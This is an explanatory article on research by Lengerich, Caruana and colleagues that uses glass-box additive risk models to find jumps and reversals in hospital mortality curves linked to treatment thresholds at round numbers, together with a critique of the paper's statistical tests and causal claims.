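# "Death by Round Numbers": what Rich Caruana and Benjamin Lengerich's readable risk models show about treatment thresholds in hospital data

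## Background: readable risk models and the pneumonia data

Doctors often start or change a treatment when a measurement crosses a round number. In *Death by Round Numbers and Sharp Thresholds*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2022) argued that these treatment decisions explain two patterns in hospital records: the risk of death jumps near round numbers, and in some ranges patients with worse measurements die less often than patients with better ones. They proposed using these patterns to find care that doctors could improve.

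"Death by Round Numbers" bases its argument on risk models, which predict a patient's chance of an outcome, here death, from recorded facts called features, such as age, blood pressure or a laboratory result. A person can read all the workings of a glass-box model directly, for example as one graph per feature, which is not possible with a black-box model such as a neural network or a large set of decision trees. Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research, the preprint's second author, has long argued for glass-box models in medicine, and his usual example comes from a pneumonia project he worked on in the 1990s.

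### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks. The team also trained a rule learner, a program that produces if-then rules. One of its rules assigned a lower risk of death to patients with a history of asthma than to other pneumonia patients.

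*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) describes how the team asked its doctors about the rule. The doctors regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals treat them as high-risk patients from the start, often in intensive care. The care worked so well that asthmatics died less often than other patients. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home would therefore withdraw the care that had lowered the asthmatics' risk. This distortion is called confounding by treatment. Asthma affects both a patient's health and the care the patient gets, and the records show only the combined result. The same prediction would be correct for an insurer who wants to know how many asthmatics will die under the care they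 usually get.

The team knew several ways to remove the asthma effect from the neural network, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients. They decided against using the network because it might have learned similar effects that nobody had noticed. They chose logistic regression instead, a simpler method that gives each feature a single weight. The logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see the asthma weight and change it.

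The amount of accuracy lost this way differed between the project's two datasets. A common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On the smaller dataset, with 2,287 patients, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) found that a neural network predicted best out of eleven models. Caruana and colleagues put the AUCs at 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression. On the larger dataset the gap was only about 0.02. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the larger dataset by a different measure, the share of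 predicted survivors who died, and all eight came within one percentage point of each other.

The doctors' explanation of the asthma rule is plausible, but Caruana qualifies nearly every step of it with "probably". The larger dataset also includes only inpatients. If doctors admitted asthmatics whose pneumonia was too mild to get other patients admitted, the asthmatics in the data would have died less often even with identical care.

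### Models that add up curves

The glass-box models in the later work are generalized additive models (GAMs), which statisticians invented in the 1980s. A GAM adds up one separate, freely shaped contribution from each feature. For a model of death it has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where p is the patient's chance of death, x₁ might be the patient's age, f₁ is the curve that turns an age into a contribution, and β₀ is a baseline that is the same for everyone. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The graph of one feature's contribution, with the other features accounted for, is that feature's risk curve. Each curve averages zero over the patients used for fitting, so a point above zero means more risk than the average and a point below zero means less.

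The left-hand side is the log-odds of death, the natural logarithm of the chance of death divided by the chance of survival. A 10% chance of death means odds of 1 to 9, and the natural logarithm of 1/9 is about −2.2. A feature that adds one point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which raises a 10% risk to 23% and a 50% risk to 73%. A given height on a risk curve therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed number of percentage points.

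The effect of one feature on risk sometimes depends on another. In the pneumonia data, for example, cancer raised the risk most in the youngest patients. Caruana and colleagues therefore allowed a few pairwise terms in the model. Each term depends on two features, and a reader can view it as a heat map.

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM built from many small decision trees. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released the first version under that name in *InterpretML*, an open-source software package. It was a faster implementation of the method behind the 2015 study. Fitting starts with a flat curve for each feature. The program takes one feature, say age, and fits a small tree to the model's remaining errors. The tree splits the age range at a few values and assigns a number to each interval. The program adds a small fraction of those numbers to the age curve, then does the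 same for the next feature, cycling through all the features thousands of times. The steps are small and the features take turns so that their order does not matter. If two features carry overlapping information, as two blood tests of kidney function do, the model does not assign the whole effect to whichever comes first. Each finished curve is a lookup table from a feature's value to a number of points.

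The program then repeats the fitting on random resamples of the patients, averages the resulting curves to get the final curve, and uses the spread between them for the error bars. Caruana and colleagues used 100 repeats and called the results "pseudo-errorbars", since this kind of resampling tends to understate the uncertainty of complex models. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, call the procedure "only heuristically justified" and derive intervals with a mathematical guarantee for a modified EBM. But their theory assumes that each true curve has a limited slope. A real jump breaks that assumption, so the guarantee does not cover jumps, which are the feature of the curves that matters most here.

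### Why trees can show a step

Statisticians have often fitted the curves of a GAM with splines, which are smooth pieces of curve joined end to end, with a penalty on sharp bends. If risk jumps at one value, a spline spreads the jump over neighbouring values, so the graph shows a slope. A decision tree can show the jump as a step, because it splits a range in two and assigns a different number to each side. The sum of thousands of trees keeps a sharp step if they split at the same value, and rises almost smoothly if their splits are scattered.

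Caruana and colleagues fitted both splines and tree-based curves to the pneumonia data. The splines captured the main trends (risk rises with age and with high fever) but missed detail, and their accuracy was closer to that of logistic regression. They concluded that the extra detail in the tree-based curves "probably reflects genuine structure". That is reasonable for the detail as a whole, but a gain in overall accuracy is only weak evidence that any single step is real, and trees can produce steps by chance where there are few patients.

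According to InterpretML's documentation page *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, a later release of the software, on 8 February 2024, stopped rotating strictly through the features by default and added smoothing, and both changes may alter the curves. Anyone who wants the older behaviour has to switch the new settings off.

### The 2015 study and the age curve

For the 2015 study, Caruana and colleagues returned to the larger pneumonia dataset, which covers 14,199 adults discharged from 78 American hospitals between July 1987 and December 1988 and records 46 features for each. Of these patients, 1,542 (10.86%) died. The authors fitted the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The GAM with pairwise terms reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.854 for the GAM without them, 0.846 for random forests (a black-box method that averages many large trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression.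 These differences are small, but they support the authors' main point that a readable model need not be less accurate than an unreadable one on data of this kind.

The asthma pattern appeared again, now as a graph that an editor could redraw or delete. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, two patterns that the 1990s project had not recognised. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, had received earlier and more aggressive care, and recommended further investigation before anyone used the model on patients.

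Other oddities came from the form in which the researchers received the hospitals' data. The database recorded both normal and missing values as zero. Heart rate was recorded as zero for 91% of patients, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so the curve over that range was not based on any data. The laboratory and examination findings were the most abnormal ones from the first 48 hours in hospital, so some may have been measured after treatment began.

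Age does not have these problems. Its contribution is flat at about −0.27 points up to age 50, rises slowly to 66 and then faster, crosses zero at around 70, and reaches +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86. Going by this curve alone, the odds of death at 86 are nearly 1.9 times the odds at 50. The curve has small jumps at 67 and 86. The whole rise from 82 to 86, including the second jump, adds only 0.15 points, which raises the odds by about 16%.

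The project's logistic regression could not have shown the jumps at ages 67 and 86, because medical experts had sorted ages into bands and each jump falls inside one: 64 to 68 and 84 to 88. When Caruana and colleagues gave their own model the experts' bands instead of the exact measurements, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

The authors suggested that the jump in risk at 67 might reflect retirement at around 65, which could change how active people are, what insurance they have and how soon they see a doctor. They found the jump at 86 harder to explain. Doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, perhaps without meaning to, or the jump might be an artefact, since the error bars are wider from that age on. The authors dismissed an apparent fall in risk above 100 as probable overfitting, meaning that the model had fitted chance features of a few patients. More generally, they listed five possible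 sources for such details: overfitting, correlation with other recorded features, interaction with those features, the influence of unrecorded features, and real events such as retirement or a change of insurer. One check they proposed was to fit the model to another sample of patients and see whether the jump at 86 reappeared.

So in 2015 treatment was one candidate among several, and round numbers did not come into it. Neither 67 nor 86 is one.

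### From the age curve to "Death by Round Numbers"

By 2022 Caruana was much more definite. On a slide in his talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, he warned "Beware of jumps at round numbers" and attributed such jumps "almost always" to human, social or policy effects. The warning comes first in a list of lessons from the pneumonia model, just above the asthma rule. It is a rule of thumb from someone who has looked at a great many risk curves, and the slide gives no count of the jumps behind "almost always". The BIRS video list, *Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), dates the talk to 2 May 2022; BIRS is a mathematics research station in Banff, Canada.

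The first preprint had gone online the day before, under the full title *Death by Round Numbers and Sharp Thresholds: How to Avoid Dangerous AI EHR Recommendations* (EHR stands for electronic health records). The title is about the danger of AI systems that learn from hospital data, but the abstract dealt mostly with medical practice. Lengerich and colleagues described jumps and reversals in four datasets, and reported that both had weakened over decades of better care but had not disappeared.

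Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues posted the second version of *Death by Round Numbers* on 28 November 2022, with a new subtitle, *Glass-Box Machine Learning Uncovers Biases in Medical Practice*. This version gave the method more prominence and added a systematic, automated search for the jumps and reversals that readers had previously found by eye in the graphs. The new abstract also made two bolder claims, that all accurate models learn these effects while only interpretable ones reveal them, and that one reversal corresponds to 8,000 excess deaths a year in the United States.

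Three years later, on 21 November 2025, the paper appeared in the journal npj Digital Medicine as *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025). The title no longer mentions death or machine learning, and the abstract no longer includes the figure of 8,000 deaths. In the discussion, the authors still warn about AI systems trained on hospital records, but their main recommendation is now that the people who write clinical guidelines periodically re-examine their thresholds. They do not ask hospitals to give up the simple scoring systems that intensive-care doctors use, which they accept as practical under pressure.

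## How a treatment threshold marks a risk curve

To recognize a badly placed treatment threshold in hospital records, guideline writers need to distinguish three kinds of risk. Untreated risk is the risk a patient would face without the treatment, and treated risk is the risk that patient would face with it. Observed risk is the risk in the records, which include both treated and untreated patients.

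### How treatment changes observed risk

For patients with the same measurement c, observed risk is the average of untreated and treated risk, weighted by the chance of treatment:

observed risk(c) = π(c) × treated risk(c) + (1 − π(c)) × untreated risk(c)

where π(c) is the share of patients with measurement c who get the treatment. If a treatment lowers the risk of death from 25% to 20% and 30% of patients get it, observed risk is 23.5%. The formula assumes that doctors decide by c alone. If they pick out the sicker patients among those with the same c, the treated group would have died more often even without treatment, and a comparison of the two groups' death rates understates the benefit.

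A risk model that receives no treatment data estimates observed risk, which is lower than untreated risk wherever the treatment works, as van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues explain in *Prediction meets causal inference* (2020). Their example is QRISK3, which predicts a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke over ten years. Its developers selected people who were not taking statins but ignored any statins these people started later, so the predictions already include some of the drugs' benefit. According to Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia in *Treatment Drop-in* (2021), anyone who offers treatment to people with a high predicted risk implicitly assumes that the prediction is their untreated risk, the same error that made the asthma rule dangerous. Lengerich and colleagues also distinguish observed from untreated risk in the notes to their code, and they count monitoring, diagnostic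 tests and patients' own behaviour as treatment.

Researchers can sometimes estimate untreated risk from records, but van Geloven and colleagues list three conditions for doing so. The records must include whatever influenced both the doctors' decisions and the patients' outcomes. Every kind of patient must have had some chance of going without the treatment. And an untreated patient's risk must be the same as it would be if the treatment did not exist. Randomised trials satisfy the first condition by design, but *From algorithms to action* notes that single trials are generally too small for modelling many patient characteristics.

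Lengerich and colleagues assume that untreated risk usually changes smoothly with a measurement. They look for shapes in observed risk that a smooth biological process would be unlikely to produce, and they do not try to remove all the confounding.

### A worked example

To learn whether a measurement can guide treatment, statisticians often plot risk against that measurement, with one curve per treatment, as in the University of Washington's *Evaluating marker performance* (2017). If death is the only outcome that matters, the best treatment threshold is where the curves for treated and untreated patients cross.

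In this invented example, a patient's risk of death without treatment is 0.05 + 0.05c, where a higher c means a sicker patient. With treatment, the risk is 0.20 at every value of c. The two risks are equal at c = 3, so treatment raises the risk for patients below that value and lowers it for patients above it.

Suppose every doctor starts treatment at 4. Observed risk climbs to 25% just below 4 and drops to 20% at 4. Patients between 3 and 4 go without a treatment that would help them. If 1,000 patients are spread evenly over that range, their average untreated risk is 22.5%, so about 225 of them die. With treatment, about 200 would die, so the late threshold leads to about 25 avoidable deaths.

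With a strict threshold at 2, observed risk jumps from 15% to 20%. Patients between 2 and 3 get a treatment that harms them, which again causes 25 avoidable deaths among 1,000 patients spread evenly over that range. A strict threshold at 3 produces no jump, only a bend where the rising line turns flat. In this example, a drop in risk at the threshold therefore means that doctors treat too late and should lower it, and a rise means that they treat too early and should raise it.

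The drop at 4 is evidence that patients just below 4 would benefit from treatment, but the records would not show how far to move the threshold. With a strict threshold at 4, no patient below 4 is treated, so the data don't include the risk for treated patients between 3 and 4. We know the crossing point is at 3, and can calculate the figure of 25 deaths, only because we invented the treated curve.

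Doctors rarely follow one number so strictly. Suppose instead that the chance of treatment rises steadily from 0 at c = 3 to 1 at c = 5. Between those values,

observed risk = 0.20 + 0.05(c − 3) − 0.025(c − 3)²

This rises to a peak of 22.5% at c = 4 and falls back to 20% at c = 5. Patients at 5 are sicker than patients at 4 but die less often, because all of them get the treatment and only half of the patients at 4 do. This is a counter-causal reversal without a jump. The best threshold is still 3. The peak is at 4 because that is where the benefit of treating a larger share of patients exactly offsets the rise in untreated risk.

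The gradual pattern produces a smoother risk curve but more avoidable deaths, about 33 among 2,000 patients spread evenly between 3 and 5, compared with 25 under the strict threshold at 4. Lengerich and colleagues expect more personalised medicine to both smooth and flatten risk curves. Flattening the peak would save lives in this example, but a curve can lose its jumps without any improvement in care.

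A GAM would show these risks in log-odds rather than percentages. The drop at 4 would be about 0.29 and the jump at 2 about 0.35, though each is five percentage points.

### The eight simulations

Lengerich and colleagues ran eight simulations of this kind, combining four kinds of treatment benefit with two patterns of care. The treatment flattens risk, limits risk, reduces the measurement itself, or gives a constant benefit. Care either follows the threshold strictly or is loosely guided by it. The table applies one simple version of each benefit to the invented example, and its numbers do not come from the paper.

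| Benefit | Treated risk | Strict threshold at 2 | Strict threshold at 4 | Treatment rising from c = 3 to c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattens risk | 20% for everyone | Jump from 15% to 20% | Drop from 25% to 20% | Peak at 4 |
| Limits risk | Untreated risk, but never above 20% | No change | Drop from 25% to 20% | Peak at 4 |
| Reduces the measurement | Untreated risk of a patient with half the measurement | Drop from 15% to 10% | Drop from 25% to 15% | Peak at 3.5 |
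| Constant benefit | Untreated risk minus 5 points | Drop from 15% to 10% | Drop from 25% to 20% | No peak |

In the paper's main figure, treatment flattens the risk curve. The caption describes this as a simplified, short-term view in which treatment can do harm if it comes too early. Risk jumps upward at the threshold only if treatment does harm there. With a constant benefit, the two curves never cross, and treating everyone would minimize deaths. Any threshold then produces a drop in risk, even one that doctors chose sensibly because the treatment is scarce or has serious side effects. Lengerich and colleagues leave the question of how to weigh benefits against drawbacks to future research.

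They also write that loose adherence turns the jump into a reversal, which is true in many cases but not all. With the constant benefit in the table, observed risk keeps rising between 3 and 5, but half as fast as before. It would fall only if the chance of treatment went from 0 to 1 within less than one unit of c. A rule can therefore leave patients without a useful treatment and produce neither a jump nor a peak.

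The simulations show that treatment thresholds alone can produce both shapes, but not how often thresholds cause the jumps and peaks in real records.

### The test for jumps

To search real data, Lengerich and colleagues fit an EBM, whose curves consist of many small steps. They then examine every cut point on every curve. Their published code includes one function for each shape, `find_and_plot_discontinuities` and `find_and_plot_non_monotonicities`.

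The jump test asks whether a step explains the deaths better than a slope would. Let f be the curve for one feature, with cut points t₁, t₂, … and heights y₁, y₂, … in log-odds. To test the cut point tⱼ, the program makes a copy of the curve, g, and replaces the part between the neighbouring cut points with a straight line:

g(x) = yⱼ₋₁ + (yⱼ₊₁ − yⱼ₋₁) × (x − tⱼ₋₁) / (tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ₋₁), for x from tⱼ₋₁ up to tⱼ₊₁

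Everywhere else g equals f. The program then compares the model's log-likelihood with the stepped curve and with the straightened one. Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the observed outcomes, so a higher value means a better fit. The test statistic T is the stepped curve's log-likelihood minus the straightened curve's, so a positive T means the stepped curve fits better.

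The printed formula for T appears to be incomplete. It adds up differences between the two curves, with a sign that depends on each patient's outcome, but it omits the normalising term of a logistic likelihood. Let Yᵢ be 1 if patient i died and 0 if the patient survived. Let ηᵢ be the patient's total log-odds of death under the full model, and hᵢ the same total with g in place of f. The standard formula gives

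T = Σᵢ [Yᵢ(ηᵢ − hᵢ) − log(1 + exp(ηᵢ)) + log(1 + exp(hᵢ))]

The log(1 + exp) terms penalise a model that predicts too many deaths. Without them, if Yᵢ is 0 or 1, a curve could improve its score without limit by moving upward. The paper justifies its shorter formula by the additivity of the GAM. Additivity cancels the other features from ηᵢ − hᵢ, but not from the log(1 + exp) terms, so a patient's other features still affect T. The error may be only in the printed equation.

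Even a real jump is hard to detect without many patients near it. Suppose risk is 25% just below a cut point and 20% just above it, and 1,000 patients are spread evenly between the neighbouring cut points. T would average about 0.6, so the outcomes would be only about 1.8 times as probable under the step as under the slope. A ratio of 20 would require about 5,000 patients in that range.

The comparison can also favour steps that are not real. The EBM fitted the stepped curve to the data, but the program derives the straight line from that curve without refitting the line. If the same patients are used for fitting and testing, T tends to be positive even where the true risk is smooth. The search also covers many cut points on many curves, so some cut points will score highly by chance. The paper's methods section sets no minimum value for T and describes no correction for the number of comparisons.

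Lengerich and colleagues rely on resampling to identify uncertain results, using 100 rounds instead of the software's default of 10. They acknowledge that some apparent jumps may come from ranges with few patients. Wide error bars can reveal many of these jumps, but resampling does not remove the advantage a curve has when it is judged on the data it was fitted to.

### The test for peaks

The test for reversals ignores how steep a curve is and considers only its direction. For each cut point the program calculates a slope:

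sⱼ = (yⱼ₊₁ − yⱼ₋₁) / (tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ₋₁)

The paper prints the numerator as yⱼ₊₁ − yⱼ − 1, apparently a misprint for yⱼ₊₁ − yⱼ₋₁. As printed, the formula would give a negative slope unless the curve rose by more than one point from one cut point to the next, so the search would miss nearly every rise.

The program discards slopes of zero and records the others as plus or minus. It then applies changepoint detection, a statistical method for finding where the pattern in a sequence changes. In the example with gradual treatment, the signs are plus up to c = 4 and minus from there to 5, so the method should place a change at 4. A single minus among many pluses is weaker evidence of a change, because it may be noise. A drawback of using only signs is that a long, very shallow decline counts as much as a steep one.

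The search keeps peaks, where the curve changes from rising to falling, and discards valleys. Many measurements, such as body temperature, have a healthy middle range with danger on both sides, so a valley can be explained without treatment. A peak means that patients with intermediate values die more often than patients on either side, which is harder to explain biologically if higher values mean worse disease. Creatinine in the pneumonia data has both a valley near 1 mg/dL and a peak near 3.5. However, the filter relies on medical expectation, and the calculation itself does not distinguish biology from treatment.

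The two tests detect different patterns of care. In the invented example, a strict threshold at 2 produces a jump but no decline, so only the jump test could detect it. A strict threshold at 4 produces a single sharp drop, which gives the peak test only one or two minus signs. Gradual treatment produces a clear peak that the jump test should not detect.

### From a shape to a cause

Both tests use only observed risk, so they can locate a shape in the risk curve but can't identify its cause. Regression discontinuity, an established method, estimates a treatment's effect from a jump. According to Cattaneo and Titiunik's *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (2025), the method requires a threshold that the researcher knows in advance and, where doctors follow it imperfectly, data on who received the treatment.

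The method compares patients just above the threshold with those just below it. The two groups are often alike because patients fall on one side or the other by chance. In *Regression Discontinuity for Causal Effect Estimation in Epidemiology*, Oldenburg, Moscoe and Bärnighausen (2016) give the example of the CD4 count, a blood measurement that determined when people with HIV could start treatment. The count varies with measurement error, exercise and smoking, so two equally sick people can get results on opposite sides of the threshold.

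When adherence to the threshold is imperfect, the researcher divides the jump in the outcome by the jump in the chance of treatment. In the invented example, if the chance of treatment rises from 30% to 70% at c = 4 and observed risk drops from 23.5% to 21.5%, dividing the 2-point drop by 0.4 gives the true benefit at that value, 5 points. Without the treatment data, nobody could tell this case from one in which every patient above 4 got a treatment that lowered risk by only 2 points. The result applies to patients near the threshold whose treatment depended on the threshold.

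A treatment threshold may also leave no mark. Cattaneo and Titiunik discuss a study by Goulden and colleagues of 156,028 emergency patients who had a blood test for a suspected clot in the lung. Patients above the test's cutoff were much more likely to have a scan with contrast dye, which doctors feared might harm the kidneys. The estimated effect of crossing the cutoff on a standard measure of long-term kidney function was −0.1 units (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 1.1). A search for jumps in kidney function would probably have missed this threshold, even though it strongly affected care.

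When there is a jump, Cattaneo and Titiunik recommend checking whether patients' age or other characteristics jump at the same value, whether the number of patients does, and whether similar jumps appear where no treatment rule applies. A failed check is evidence against treatment as the explanation, but passing every check does not prove that treatment caused the jump. If another part of care changes at the same threshold, researchers cannot tell from the jump which change was responsible. An EBM adjusts for recorded characteristics, but the jump test includes none of these checks.

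Matching a jump to a number in a guideline is not conclusive either, because doctors may use a different number. In *Bayesian regression discontinuity design with unknown cutoff*, Kowalska, van de Wiel and van der Pas (2024) estimate the threshold from the data, relying mainly on where the chance of treatment jumps. In records from an HIV treatment programme, their estimate differed from the official threshold. They also describe a Dutch register of joint replacements in which some hospitals choose a surgical technique by the patient's age, each with its own cutoff. Researchers cannot find out which hospital treated which patient. The pneumonia data come from 78 hospitals, which could also have used different thresholds. If each hospital kept strictly to its own, the pooled chance of treatment would rise in many small steps, and the risk curve could look as if the hospitals had loosely followed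 a single rule.

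## What the hospital data show, and whether treatment explains it

Lengerich and colleagues fitted their models to the pneumonia records from 78 American hospitals and to three versions of MIMIC, a public series of intensive-care datasets from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-II provided 24,509 hospitalizations, MIMIC-III 27,349 and MIMIC-IV 76,540. They used the three versions to follow one hospital's care over time, and MIMIC-IV to check which treatments patients received. They describe the period as three decades, though they date the oldest curves to the early 2000s and the newest to the 2010s.

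### The pneumonia patients

Blood urea nitrogen (BUN) and creatinine are waste products that build up in the blood when the kidneys fail, so risk should rise with both. Risk climbs steeply as BUN rises from 30 to 40 mg/dL, then stays level up to 80. In women the climb is more gradual, from 30 to 50, and Lengerich and colleagues infer that doctors followed a BUN threshold more strictly for men. Above a creatinine level of 5 mg/dL, which indicates advanced kidney failure, risk falls as creatinine rises.

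Risk rises abruptly when systolic blood pressure (the higher number in a reading) falls below 80 mmHg, which "Death by Round Numbers" attributes to a threshold-based protocol. But the list of 46 features that Caruana and colleagues published for the same dataset in 2015 includes diastolic pressure, the lower number, but not systolic. One of the two papers may have mislabelled the feature, or the later study may have used a different selection of features. The difference matters because a systolic pressure of 80 is an emergency, while a diastolic pressure of 80 is normal.

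The three reversals in medical history from the 2015 study appeared again. With other recorded features accounted for, a history of chest pain lowered the odds of death by more than 30%, asthma by 20% and chronic lung disease by 18%. For a patient at the dataset's average risk of 10.9%, cutting the odds by 30% lowers the risk to about 7.9%, and cutting them by 20% lowers it to about 8.9%. Lengerich and colleagues report that these results do not depend on the type of model, so a quirk of the EBM is an unlikely cause. But every model learned from the same records, so their agreement can't show whether the pattern came from better care or from how patients were selected for admission. Round numbers play no part in these results because the three histories are yes-or-no features.

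### Changes at one Boston hospital

In the oldest MIMIC data, BUN had a large effect on risk, which rose steeply from 20 to 35 mg/dL and then leveled off up to 100. By MIMIC-IV the effect was small. Lengerich and colleagues attribute the change to better treatment protocols and the use of BUN in combination with other measurements. They may be right, but they kept any feature recorded in at least two of the three versions, so the three models may have had different inputs. An EBM divides overlapping information among features, so adding another measure of kidney function could shrink the BUN curve without any change in care.

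The jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 also became smoother over the years, but a rise at 80 persisted in all three versions. "Death by Round Numbers" suggests that hospitals could reduce that rise by changing how they treat elderly patients. In the pneumonia data, the age curve jumped at 67 and 86.

The sodium curve changed less. Patients with a blood sodium between 135 and 145 mEq/L, the healthy range, have a low risk of death, and risk rises on both sides of that range. At 150, however, it starts to fall, and patients above 155 appear safer than patients at 145. At about the same point, doctors start giving more water and electrolyte replacement, such as dextrose solution and dilute saline. "Death by Round Numbers" concludes that doctors treat severe cases aggressively and mild cases too little.

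For creatinine, the reversal grew stronger between MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. In the newest data, risk is highest between 3 and 5 mg/dL and drops sharply above that, eventually falling below the risk of patients with healthy levels. Lengerich and colleagues link the drop to continuous renal replacement therapy, a form of dialysis that filters the patient's blood around the clock. Its use rises sharply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. They suggest that offering it to more patients with lower creatinine could save lives.

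### Comparing the curves with treatment

The sodium and creatinine graphs are the study's best evidence that treatment caused risk to change direction, because they show that care at this hospital changed in the same ranges. Lengerich and colleagues go further and write that they "de-confound the effects of treatment from the underlying biological risk". Treatment rates alone can't separate the two, because they show how many patients received dialysis at each creatinine level but not how those patients would have fared without it.

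The creatinine levels at which risk changes only partly fit the treatment explanation. If dialysis saves lives, observed risk should drop at 3 mg/dL, where dialysis use first jumps, but risk is highest between 3 and 5. In another graph of MIMIC-IV data, risk peaks at 3.5 and then falls, well before the second jump in dialysis use at 6. "Death by Round Numbers" describes two sharp increases in dialysis use, not the steady increase from 3 to 6 that could produce a peak in between.

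They also point out that 3.5 mg/dL is a cutoff in APACHE II and SOFA, two scoring systems that intensive-care doctors use to judge how ill a patient is. Crossing the cutoff adds points to a patient's score, which may influence doctors. But the score is not an instruction to start dialysis, and the reported jumps in dialysis are at 3 and 6 mg/dL.

Several numbers can therefore count as a match. In the notes to their code, Lengerich and colleagues mark sharp bends in the pneumonia curve at 3 and 5 mg/dL, while the 2025 article places its peak at 3.5. For BUN in the pneumonia data, the article gives 40 mg/dL in the text and 35 in the caption. If multiples of 5 count as round ages, one age in five is round. Similarly, if multiples of 0.5 count as round for creatinine, one in five values to one decimal place is round. Jumps at 50, 55, 60 and 80 would be an unlikely coincidence if they were the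 only ones in the MIMIC age curves. But the article's main text doesn't report how many jumps the search detected or what share fell on round numbers, so readers can't calculate how likely these matches would be by chance.

The direction of a jump also helps test whether treatment explains it. If doctors started a helpful treatment when blood pressure fell below 80, risk should drop there, but the pneumonia curve shows a rise. Treatment could explain that rise only if it did harm at 80. A simpler possibility is that the body copes with falling pressure up to a point and then fails. The BUN curve is also ambiguous. Its rise bends into a plateau, but a well-placed threshold would produce the same shape if treatment flattened risk, so the plateau alone does not suggest that doctors should treat earlier.

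Treatment could more easily explain a rise in risk at age 80, because doctors may withhold care from older patients rather than start it. But Lengerich and colleagues don't show treatment rates by age, and for the pneumonia patients they show no treatment rates of any kind.

### Other explanations

Some jumps may come from how hospitals recorded the data. In the pneumonia dataset, where normal and missing values both appear as zero, Caruana and colleagues found that most patients had a BUN of zero. The BUN curve above zero is therefore based on the minority of patients with a recorded, often abnormal, result. If the blood pressure data have a gap above 80, like the one in the heart rates, the jump there could mark the edge of the gap. The 2025 article's description of the data does not mention the use of zero for normal and missing values.

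Differences between patients could also explain the reversal in creatinine. Muscle produces creatinine, so a frail patient with little muscle can have failing kidneys and only a moderate creatinine level. Science Codex's *Serum creatinine-to-cystatin C ratio predicts mortality* describes a study of 1,588 intensive-care patients who all received continuous dialysis. Cystatin C, another marker of kidney function, depends less on muscle. Patients with more creatinine relative to cystatin C were less likely to die within 30 or 90 days, even after adjustment for other factors. Since everyone got dialysis, access to it can't explain the difference. The study used a ratio rather than creatinine alone, so it does not reproduce the MIMIC curve, but it shows how higher creatinine could go with better survival for reasons unrelated to treatment.

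Long-term kidney patients are another possible cause. Someone on regular dialysis may arrive with a creatinine of 8 that has been stable for years, and can easily be in less danger than a patient at 4 whose kidneys failed yesterday because of a severe infection.

The timing of the creatinine measurement could also matter. Creatinine climbs over days after the kidneys stop working, so patients who die quickly never reach the highest values. Dialysis removes creatinine from the blood, which could move very sick patients into the middle of the range. Lengerich and colleagues report that the pneumonia measurements come from the first 48 hours in hospital, but they give no window for MIMIC.

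The creatinine curve shows risk with BUN and the other features held fixed. Patients with very high creatinine usually have high BUN too, and their total predicted risk includes both contributions. So if the curve falls below its value at healthy creatinine levels, that doesn't necessarily mean that people with failing kidneys die less often than people with healthy ones.

Searching for a threshold can also turn one up where none exists. Giannoni, Baruah and colleagues (2014), in *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?*, simulated 1,500 patients whose yearly risk of death rose smoothly, with no step, from almost zero to 15%. When they looked for the cutoff that best separated high-risk from low-risk patients, they always found one, typically near the average patient's value. In 33 published studies of heart failure, the reported cutoffs for one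 exercise measurement ranged from 10 to 18, and the statistically significant ones closely followed the average for each study's patients.

The jump test in "Death by Round Numbers" is stricter than this because it compares a step with a slope instead of just splitting the patients in two. Still, the natural control would be to run the test on simulated patients whose risk changes smoothly and count how many jumps it wrongly detects. The main text of the 2025 article doesn't report such a control.

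Lengerich and colleagues rely on adjustment for many features and on resampling, but neither deals with unrecorded differences between patients or with a consistent quirk in the records. They partly accept this, acknowledging that their data leave out many considerations about individual patients, that their findings depend on the quality of the datasets, and that their model of treatment decisions is simplified.

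### Evidence that doctors act on round numbers

Doctors sometimes treat patients differently on either side of a round number, even when no guideline tells them to. *Behavioral Heuristics in Coronary-Artery Bypass Graft Surgery* (Olenski, Zimerman and colleagues, 2020) studied Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, who had a heart attack within two weeks of their 80th birthday. Surgeons performed bypass operations on 7.0% of those admitted before the birthday (308 of 4,426) and 5.3% of those admitted after it (265 of 5,036). The paper attributes the difference to left-digit bias, the habit of judging a number by its first digit, which makes 80 seem much older than 79.

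The older group also had a higher death rate within 30 days, 19.8% compared with 17.7% in the younger group. The gap was 2.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 3.7) after adjustment for patients' characteristics.

This design is close to a regression discontinuity and gives stronger evidence than a jump in a risk curve. Olenski and colleagues chose the age of 80 in advance, compared similar people at most four weeks apart in age, and measured treatment as well as deaths. They also repeated the surgery comparison at the three birthdays before the 80th and the three after, and found no comparable gap.

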